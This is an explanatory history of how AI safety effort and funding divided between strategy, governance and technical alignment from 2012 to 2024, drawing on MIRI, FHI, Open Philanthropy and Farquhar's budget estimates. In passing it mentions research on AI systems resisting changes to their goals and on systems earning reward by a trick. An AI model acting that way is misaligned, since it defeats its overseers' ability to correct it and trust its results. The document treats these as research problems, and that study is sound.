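# How AI safety work was divided between strategy, governance and technical alignment, 2012 to 2024

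## Three kinds of work, and how two institutes divided them, 2012 to 2014

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. People in the field do three main kinds of work: some study what ought to be done, some try to shape the rules and institutions around AI, and some try to make the systems themselves safe. In 2012 two small institutes, one in California and one at Oxford, did nearly all of this work. The field has since grown many times over, and its members have argued throughout about which kind of work was being neglected.

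AI strategy research is the study of how AI may develop and which actions now would most improve the outcome. It helps people choose between other kinds of work. In 2013, for example, Katja Grace compiled data on how fast algorithms had improved in six areas of computing, because that pace bears on how suddenly AI might overtake people.

AI governance work covers research, policy drafting, advocacy and public service aimed at the norms, laws and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. An early example is the chapter on existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) that Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Its scope was wider than AI.

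Technical alignment research is mathematical, conceptual or experimental research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. In the early years its practitioners called it "Friendly AI research", and a typical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI may rewrite its own program, but only when it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI can safely trust only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, so the system becomes weaker with each rewrite.

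Arguments about the balance between these kinds of work rely on neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. The reasoning is that each additional researcher adds less than the one before. If every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress, one more researcher in a field of ten adds about ten times as much as one more in a field of a hundred. But a problem may attract few people because few people can do anything useful about it, and that possibility was central to the field's first big disagreement over priorities. Counts of people often use full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two people working half-time count as one.

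### The two institutes in 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000 to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. By 2012 it also ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, which it had held every year since 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It also trained people in rational thinking, through a group that took the name Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in spring 2012. Many of SIAI's recruits came through LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

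Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from November 2011, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that outreach had taken most of the institute's effort from 2006 until early 2013. Its published Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, four in operations and one, Yudkowsky, in research.

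The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. They wrote 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and focused largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom had begun in 2009 grew longer than the rest. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so it never worked purely on strategy, but most of its work belonged to what it later called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run future.

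### MIRI puts mathematics first

SIAI gave up its side activities over the winter. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, CFAR became a separate organisation, and in January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would also do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and it pointed out that FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had a university prestige it could not match.

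The announcement sorted the institute's research into three kinds. Expository research means writing clearly about what experts know but have left in conversations and old mailing lists. Strategic research studies how technologies will evolve and which interventions look most promising. Friendly AI research is divided into philosophy problems that nobody can yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and mathematics problems, such as the Löbian obstacle.

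MIRI did not think strategy worthless. It expected one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had already given it most of January to March. If both worked full time, that is about 1.2 FTE over the year, a lot for so small a place. But strategy would take only a minority of the research budget, for three reasons:

- Good strategic research is difficult to buy. Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was not clearly written up.
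- MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side.
- Mathematics gains academic traction more easily. Strategic work is speculative and rests on assumptions that other researchers may not share, whereas a mathematician can take up a crisply stated problem without caring about AI risk at all.

Some evidence supported the last of these. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Mathematics was also cheap to try. A one-week workshop with four participants in November 2012 had produced a new probabilistic logic, and MIRI estimated that further workshops would cost about $5,000 each.

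Of the three reasons, comparative advantage applies only to MIRI. Traction is a reason to choose the easier work only if that work is worth about as much. The difficulty of buying strategic research is the one that applies to the whole field, and insiders were partly responsible for it because they had not written up their analysis.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer whose decision theory had influenced MIRI's circle, pressed these points in comments on the site later in 2013. He argued that there were obviously too few talented people working on strategy, and he saw no downside to interesting more of them in it. Yet MIRI devoted its workshops to Friendly AI theory and, he wrote, made "almost no efforts" to draw people into strategy. He also thought the technical push might do net harm, because Friendly AI problems are close to the problems of building powerful AI, and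 people whom MIRI attracted with interesting mathematics might move from one to the other. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous.

Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He wrote strategic analyses himself and interviewed experts, MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and "most of MIRI's publications are about strategy, not about FAI" (Friendly AI). He added that technical problems attract the most gifted young people, some of whom later turn to strategy. He gave the example of Paul Christiano, who was drawn in by a puzzle about cryptographic boxes for AI and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the field. He also argued that only people who tried to build Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how hard it is compared with AI in general. Wei Dai asked what strategic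 information the workshops had produced so far. Muehlhauser conceded that they had produced very little, since they had only just begun.

He was right about the publications. MIRI's review of its strategic and expository output in 2013 lists 12 papers and book chapters (the four chapters dated from 2011 and 2012), 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews. The institute counted five papers and seven technical reports on Friendly AI. So even in the year MIRI put mathematics first, the two sides were level on formal papers and strategy was far ahead on everything else. But the count doesn't fully answer Wei Dai's objection, which was about recruitment. The 35 researchers who attended MIRI's five workshops that year came to do mathematics.

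Muehlhauser and Wei Dai were partly talking about different things when they discussed how hard it was to buy strategic research. Muehlhauser meant insights new to insiders, and he thought Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had already found most of the easy ones. Wei Dai meant strategy that the public could read and check, which he found easy enough to produce himself and which people could add to without catching up on unpublished knowledge. He also noted that MIRI was cutting expository work while complaining that so little was written up, and Muehlhauser amended the April announcement to say that he doubted only the value of exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase". In its review, MIRI moved somewhat closer to Wei Dai's view. It acknowledged an uncommonly large backlog of finished but unexplained strategic research, and judged that explaining existing work tended to be worth more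 per unit of effort than doing new strategic work.

MIRI did not change course, however. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published in June, had the institute finish a few pending strategy projects and then leave most strategy work to FHI, and to CSER and the new Future of Life Institute if they hired researchers. MIRI would leave most outreach to the same three organisations and to others such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had tested and validated its new focus. He said the technical problems had proved tractable, and AI researchers who had heard about the risk were starting to ask what they could do about it. This was MIRI's assessment of its own work, and Muehlhauser's review of 2013 had noted that the workshops led to less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped.

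### Bostrom's advice

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and ended with a different order of priorities. In the last chapter, Bostrom describes a discovery as getting information earlier than it would otherwise have come, so research is worth most where people need the answer before some deadline, in this case the arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans. Because well-meant efforts might backfire, he preferred problems whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios. He also wanted them to be "elastic", meaning that one extra unit of effort produces considerable progress.

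He proposed two objectives that he thought fit best. One was strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a whole course of action to be mistaken. The other was capacity-building, which meant assembling donors and researchers who take the future seriously and can turn to new priorities as these become clear. He discussed technical safety work later in the chapter and warned that some of it might also speed up AI. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists this work among the other interventions that might be cost-effective.

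The two positions were compatible, because Bostrom was advising a field and MIRI was choosing for one organisation. But Bostrom and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much extra strategy work would achieve. Bostrom thought a small extra investment in strategic analysis could make a relatively large difference, because so few people had looked into it. Muehlhauser, whose staff had given more than 100 hours of comments on drafts of the book, got the opposite impression from MIRI's strategy work in 2013. He wrote in the review that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get evidence that merely doubled the odds of one answer to an important strategic question over another. Neither had much evidence for his view, because nobody had yet tried strategy research at scale.

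Bostrom's preference for robustly good projects also drew an objection. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* wrote that it looks like aversion to ambiguity, and that a consequentialist should pick the project with the highest expected value. The preference makes sense if people tend to overrate their own plans, but the commenter did not find Bostrom making that argument.

### Was the field heavy on strategy?

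The closest thing to a baseline for spending is a spreadsheet of 2014 to 2017 budgets compiled by Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Only two of the spreadsheet's 45 rows show spending in 2014: $0.95m at MIRI, all of which Farquhar classed as technical, and $0.80m at FHI, all of which he classed as strategy. Technical work therefore made up 54 per cent of the $1.75m total.

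The split is too simple. MIRI was still paying for strategy in 2014, as it finished old projects, published interviews and prepared a reading guide to Bostrom's book, and its figure also covers operations staff. Moving $75,000 of it, about 8 per cent, from technical work to strategy would make the two sides equal. There are also errors in the other direction, because FHI's figure includes its technical safety research. *Link dump: Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, a list on LessWrong, shows that Armstrong was writing about "utility indifference", a way to stop an AI from resisting changes to its goals, as early as 2010. FHI also had £0.9m from the insurer Amlin for work on systemic risk between 2013 and 2016, according to Sandberg, and some of that may be included in the $0.80m. The figures can only support an estimate of about half and half.

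The balance between strategy and technical research depends on the measure. The field's publications leaned clearly towards strategy, at MIRI through 2013 and at FHI throughout the period. Funding was roughly balanced in 2014. Staff time is the hardest to judge, because before 2013 most of it at SIAI went to conferences, community-building and administration rather than to strategy or technical research.

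Governance work hardly existed. Farquhar's spreadsheet has no category for it, and FHI did not start a governance programme until 2017. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a "windfall clause", under which firms would pledge in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. There was also a little advice to government, such as Beckstead and Ord's chapter. But strategy researchers produced this work on the side, and neither institute had a team to turn such ideas into rules.

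## Technical research outgrows strategy, 2015 to 2020

In 2014 the field spent about as much on technical work as on strategy, and by 2016 it spent roughly three times as much. Academic computer scientists, AI companies and large donors had all entered the field within a short time, and most of the work they did or funded was technical. Governance became a separate field in the same years, partly by taking over work that people had been calling strategy.

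### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited leading AI researchers to its first conference, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 (FLI, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). That month it also published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signers included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk said the letter had persuaded him, and gave FLI $10m for research grants. Before anyone had applied, CSER (2015), which Musk advised, announced that most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

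The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7m (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon would work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, would study how a learning system can tell when it meets a situation its designers did not anticipate. A smaller share of the money went to other work, including a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

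Musk's money covered only $6m of this round. Open Philanthropy, a funder created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 when it saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It did so partly to build the field. These were the first grants aimed at mainstream academics working on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy feared that good applicants who were turned away would lose interest in the subject. FLI told finalists that bids under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented.

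### Companies, Berkeley and a list of problems

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine-learning researchers five problems they could start on with existing systems. The problems were how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task, how to stop it from earning its reward by a trick, how to supervise it when checking its work takes a lot of effort, how to let it explore safely, and how to help it cope with conditions unlike those it was trained in. A graduate student could run experiments on these problems, whereas MIRI's Löbian obstacle concerned an AI that nobody could yet build. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, called the paper "seminal" and described OpenAI's safety work as following its suggestions.

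Paul Christiano was one of the co-authors. In 2013, Muehlhauser had cited him as someone who came to strategy through technical puzzles. By 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, so people could also move from strategy into technical work.

Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016 Google DeepMind probably had three to four full-time-equivalent safety researchers, most of them just hired, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest group.

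AI safety research also gained a base in academia. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March 2017 that it would give OpenAI $30m over three years, a much larger sum than its other grants. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records $1,995,425 in the same month, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) records $3.75m over three years that October. At $10m a year, the OpenAI grant nearly matched the $10.5m Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017.

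Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence at OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to push for alignment research and for "intensive analysis" of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also disclosed in its announcement that Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

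Hoffman (2017) criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. One commenter considered a more charitable explanation, that the money would fund a good safety programme OpenAI could not easily fund itself, but noted that the official justification would then be badly misleading. Years later, people still disagreed about what the grant had changed. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the history with Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would still have started, but would have had to raise money and create its for-profit company sooner. Another asked whether it would have lasted long enough to get $1bn from Microsoft.

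The grant is also hard to classify. Most of OpenAI's work went into advancing AI, and Farquhar put its 2017 safety spending at $0.45m. Yet Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, guesses that between 35 and 90 per cent of the grant supported governance. The low end of that range is $10.5m, seven times what Farquhar counted for all strategy work in 2016.

### Farquhar's estimate

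Farquhar published his figures in February 2017 in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post for AI Impacts. He counted organisations that said they worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines, or that people in the field named to him. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the proportion from its projects. For companies, he asked researchers roughly how much time people spent on safety, and assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer science that might prove useful for safety.

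His totals nearly double each year. The division between kinds of work comes from adding up his individual budget lines:

| Year | Total | Technical | Strategy | Other | Strategy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0.95m | $0.80m | none | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $2.35m | $0.93m | none | 28% |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $4.65m | about $1.50m | $0.39m | 23% |

"Other" means ethics, outreach and rationality training. The parts for 2016 fall slightly short of the total because of rounding.

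In 2015 almost all of the growth came from MIRI, which added $0.70m, and the three companies, which added another $0.70m between them. In 2016 technical work grew by $2.30m, of which about $1.25m came from FLI's grants and $0.90m from the companies. MIRI and Berkeley added little. Technical work's share of the total hardly changed, going from 72 to 71 per cent, while strategy's share fell as the small new categories took up more of the total.

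Company salaries could exaggerate the change, since a researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI might cost ten times as much in Farquhar's accounts while doing similar work. But strategy's share still falls without the companies, from 46 per cent to 36 and then 30. The decline is therefore fairly well supported, although the exact shares are uncertain.

Farquhar wrote in his post that strategy budgets rose by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the budget lines show a rise of about 60 per cent. He may have revised the figures after writing the text. At either rate, strategy grew more slowly than technical work, which doubled. Strategy's growth depended on FLI, which paid for the new Oxford-Cambridge centre and several small projects. FHI's own macrostrategy budget fell from $0.80m to $0.70m.

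Strategy made up about 21 per cent of the total in Farquhar's line items for 2017. He called that year's figures "a very loose guess", and they include a round $1m for CFAR.

Farquhar thought non-technical work had fallen behind because its recruiting pipeline was "less easily specified and improved". A student who wanted to work on technical safety could take a doctorate in machine learning, but AI strategy had no equivalent, so he suggested creating a master's or PhD course. Wei Dai had made a similar complaint in 2013, that nobody was trying to draw people into strategy. Cotton-Barratt told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that technical projects also have clearer feedback loops, which makes their benefits easier to model. Both explanations are plausible, but most of the gap can be explained without them. Musk had set aside most of his donation for technical research, and the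 companies that hired safety researchers were AI developers.

### Governance gets a name

Farquhar's figures include only one small team from what would become the governance field, the "Global Politics of AI" team at Yale, with a guessed budget of $20,000 in 2016 and $100,000 in 2017. Most of its members worked for little or no pay. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and an associate of FHI, told an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017 that the world urgently needed research on "AI grand strategy", according to the published transcript. Open Philanthropy funded his work at Yale that year and at FHI the next.

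In 2018 Dafoe's group at FHI became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe 2018) listed five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers. The group was larger with affiliates, and Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen of us" in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. Its work in 2018 included a report on malicious uses of AI, which more than 50 media outlets covered, and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy.

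*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that became the group's founding document, distinguished safety, which concerns how people build AI, from governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. It divided governance research into three clusters: the technical landscape, or what AI will be able to do and how soon; AI politics, or how governments, firms and publics will compete and cooperate; and ideal governance, or what institutions people would choose if they could.

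Much of this governance work had recently been called strategy, so some of the later growth in governance came from relabelling. Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) defined AI strategy research as working out how people can "best navigate the transition" to advanced AI. Dafoe's agenda used the same phrase to define AI governance, although an earlier draft of his, which Flynn quoted, had treated strategy as the whole field and governance as one of its four parts. Forecasting was relabelled too. Katja Grace's survey of when experts expect AI to exceed human performance is strategy research by any earlier definition, but it appears among GovAI's outputs for 2018.

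### Too few people, or too few answerable questions?

Carrick Flynn recruited for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme. In September 2017 he argued that the field most lacked people who could do "disentanglement research", by which he meant finding the concepts and smaller questions that would let others work on a tangled question. He took Bostrom as the model for this work. He thought the ability was rare and that the only reliable sign of it was having done such work before.

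Policy work had to wait for these people because nobody knew whether governments should want a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for accidents, and laws are hard to reverse. Flynn saw only three or four recommendations as robust: fund safety research, commit to AI for the common good, avoid arms races, and perhaps set up joint international research projects. He thought most talented people who wanted to help could not yet contribute directly, so he advised them to build careers in government and other influential places and be ready to act.

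Commenters objected to waiting. One, who claimed an inside view of policy circles in Washington, wrote that if AI strategists held back, governments would adopt "less considered policy" from other people, who would also gain influence by arriving early. Another doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results. A third argued that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which outsiders understand poorly. He imagined ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment from first principles, and expected that someone with experience of it would refute them in minutes.

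Flynn's position shows that neglectedness can be a poor guide to what an individual should work on. He thought far too few people were working on strategy, but also that most extra people would achieve little there. These can both be true if the work needs a rare ability, but then the shortage is a reason to search for the few people who have that ability rather than to send everyone. His argument for delay was weaker, because it treated waiting as safe even though other people were going to make policy anyway. He later marked the post "no longer endorsed", but *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career guide from November 2021, still listed disentanglement research as a need.

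*A case for strategy research* (2019), by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson of Convergence, a new organisation for existential risk strategy, made a more general argument for strategy work. It arranged research in levels. Work on values settles the goal, strategy finds the best plan for reaching it, and tactics works out how to carry out the plan. They proposed that the value of research at each level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while the questions are muddled, speeds up as each answer reveals new questions, and slows again once the remaining questions are minor or intractable. Effort should then move down a level. They thought extra effort should go to strategy because work on existential risk did not yet have enough strategic clarity, and because strategy research was less likely than direct action to do irreversible harm.

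A commenter called Max replied that if more strategy research were so valuable, he would expect to be able to name more useful results from the previous five years, given what FHI and others had invested. He suspected that desk research had already found most of the big considerations it could, and that the rest were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting. He preferred simpler fact-finding, such as interviewing American officials about how they understood AI. Kristoffersson agreed that strategy without any data or tactical work was useless, but expected more from combining it with both. Rozendal conceded that observing institutions from the inside carried little risk, and that the danger was in trying to change them too early.

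Slow progress is consistent with both sides of this dispute, because progress on an S-curve is slow at the start and at the end. Rozendal and colleagues took the lack of clarity as a sign that the field was near the start, while Max took the meager results as a sign that it was near the end. Max told Kristoffersson that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years.

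In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe called AI governance new and "relatively neglected". He accepted that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, was almost certain to fail. But he estimated that about 80 per cent of the value of governance research came from helping people gain the expertise, reputations and contacts to advise when a decision comes, rather than from its findings. For technical safety research, he put the share at more than half. He compared the situation to 1945 and 1946, when attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control depended on which experts had access to those in power and on details that no one could have foreseen.

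If that is right, people can usefully enter governance before the big questions have answers, and both Flynn's bottleneck and Max's complaint about thin results matter much less. But the 80 per cent is Dafoe's own guess, and an estimate of this kind makes research look worthwhile even when it finds little.

His claim of neglect was also hard to assess, because nobody can say how neglected a field is without first deciding what belongs in it. One commenter could not see what held governance together, since advising a government-run superintelligence project and reducing inequality from ordinary AI seemed to need different knowledge. He wondered whether governance just meant "all the non-technical stuff". Another commenter replied that this was basically his favourite definition. He argued that the two problems needed overlapping expertise and that it was too early to specialise. Keeping the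 category that broad may be sensible for a young field.

### Why Open Philanthropy was cautious

By 2020 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had money for governance but was unsure what to fund. It looked for "intermediate goals", changes that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI, but found few. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

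Open Philanthropy used the term "sign uncertainty" for uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm, and illustrated its effect with an example. Suppose a $1m grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, at $50,000 a unit. A funder that can accept many failed grants may still have to reject this one. Open Philanthropy wrote that it encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment.

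The reasoning is sound, but technical work had the same problem. Wei Dai had warned in 2013 that technical safety work could speed up dangerous AI, and the funder itself gave $30m to OpenAI, whose main activity was making AI more capable.

Uncertainty about whether an intervention will help or harm is a weaker objection to training people than to promoting a particular law, because trained people can change their minds. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured scholarships, career advice, expert advice to governments, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. It also backed a few specific aims, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are reliable. It lists one grant devoted almost wholly to governance for 2016, three each for 2017 and 2018, one for 2019 and 14 for 2020. The 2019 grant, $55m to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University,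 was the largest.

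## Governance funding and institutions grow, 2021 to 2024 and since

In 2021 Open Philanthropy still had more money for AI governance than it could find uses for. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, explained why in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He guessed that only a few thousand people worldwide were longtermists, meaning that they gave great moral weight to the far future, and only some of them had the skills for governance work. Most of his grants therefore went to people who did not share this outlook and might never have heard of it. He could have funded more of them if he had known which goals to pay them to pursue, but after hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field he found very little agreement about that. Research might settle the question, but he found it hard to turn that research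 into projects that someone without a longtermist outlook could carry out.

In 2013 Muehlhauser had doubted that MIRI could buy much strategic insight, and he was hardly more hopeful now. Several people, himself included, had tried to provide strategic clarity in recent years, but he was not sure the field had much more of it. Most of the work he listed as having helped him was measurement, forecasting or fact-finding, such as OpenAI's studies of how AI systems improve with more computing power and reports on semiconductor supply chains from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That supports Max, the commenter who had argued in 2019 that simple fact-finding would achieve more than further desk research on the big questions.

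Muehlhauser advised longtermists to build credibility and experience for an "AI crunch time", when a small number of officials and companies would make the decisions that mattered most. He thought it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century.

### Governments start asking for advice

Demand for advice came sooner than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

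In April 2023 the British government announced £100m for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. In November it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Canada and Australia later announced theirs.

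Officials wanted answers before strategy researchers had agreed on any, but some governance researchers had advice ready. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes a survey that asked experts from industry, universities and civil society what the companies building the most advanced AI should do to manage the risks. It says the experts agreed on a range of measures and the results circulated among policymakers in the European Union and Britain. Muehlhauser had found no such agreement two years earlier, but he had asked a harder question, since experts can agree that a company should test its models without agreeing on how AI might cause a catastrophe. The episode fits Allan Dafoe's argument that governance research helps mainly by having informed people in place when a decision comes. However, GovAI was reporting on its own success, and policymakers may have read the survey without acting on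 it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August. But in September California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required risk assessments from AI developers. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that there had been less appetite for safety policy than in 2023 and that a well-organised lobby now opposed it. He had not predicted so strong a reaction, and wondered whether safety advocates had brought some of it on themselves, since the first version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some influential opponents. He could not tell how much of the opposition would have appeared anyway, given the money at stake. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2020 that governance work could do harm as well as good, and the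 reaction to the bill is a plausible example of such harm.

### How much did governance money grow?

A dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, papers, grants and laws. Its compiler gave each event a year, an actor, a subject, a source and a level of confidence.

By this count, "foundations and strategy" fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The first figure is weak because it represents only six of nine recorded events. The category also combines macrostrategy with MIRI's mathematics, so the fall is partly a decline in one kind of technical research. The compiler warns that the counts reflect how much was recorded rather than how much happened. Recent years are recorded in far more detail, and the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from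 a review of technical safety, which favours technical events. Even so, governance was the largest subject in the last period, with 26 of the 82 events that were not grants or other payments.

Governance grants rose from $0.4m in 2018 to $18.4m in 2023, which the compiler calls roughly a 46-fold increase. Technical safety received $24.6m in 2023, so governance received 43 per cent of the combined $43.0m. That total is close to the roughly $46m that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, so the figures probably cover that funder alone.

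The series leaves out the field's largest governance grant, the $55m that launched CSET in 2019, even though the dataset records it elsewhere. That grant covered five years, or $11m a year, so the series' 2020 figure of $1.5m cannot include it. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists two more grants to CSET in 2021, of $8m and $38.92m. The series cannot include these either, because each is larger than the $3.6m it shows for all governance work that year.

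CSET can be counted here, though there is a case for leaving it out because it studies security and emerging technology in general, a much wider subject than catastrophic risk from AI. Open Philanthropy funded CSET for reasons close to the field's concerns. It thought national-security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races. It also classed the 2019 grant as almost wholly governance work.

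The table adds CSET back, with each grant spread evenly over its term. The August 2021 grant averaged about $13m a year over three years. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes it as an addition to the original support, so the two overlap. The $8m grant has no stated term and is not in the table.

| Year | Governance series | With the 2019 CSET grant | With the August 2021 grant as well |
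|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4m | $0.4m | $0.4m |
| 2020 | $1.5m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| 2021 | $3.6m | $14.6m | $20.0m |
| 2022 | $10.3m | $21.3m | $34.3m |
| 2023 | $18.4m | $29.4m | $42.4m |

The original series grew twelvefold between 2020 and 2023. With CSET included, it grew 2.4-fold or 3.4-fold. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100m. If all three of its grants are spread evenly over those seven years, the combined total about doubles, from $16.1m in 2020 to $33.0m in 2023.

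The year 2018 is a poor baseline because it was the last year before CSET existed, and measuring from it makes the rise even steeper than 46-fold. Open Philanthropy wrote that its governance spending "fluctuates greatly from year to year", depending on staff time and available opportunities. The corrected figures show a large increase in 2019, then growth of two to three and a half times by 2023. Some of that growth came before the public alarm about AI. Even the uncorrected series had reached $10.3m in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only a month.

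With CSET included, governance received more than technical research in 2023, but a fair comparison would also spread multi-year technical grants over their terms. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about $11m over five years, which would add $2.2m to the technical figure for 2023. Spreading would also move part of any multi-year grant made in 2023, whether for governance or technical research, into later years. By 2023, governance funding at Open Philanthropy had probably caught up with technical funding and may have overtaken it.

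The dataset's technical figures have a similar problem. The compiler writes that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7m in 2021, but elsewhere describes the same series as each donor's full total for the year. If the second description is right, two grants to CSET that year, totalling $46.9m, made up more than half of the "technical" peak.

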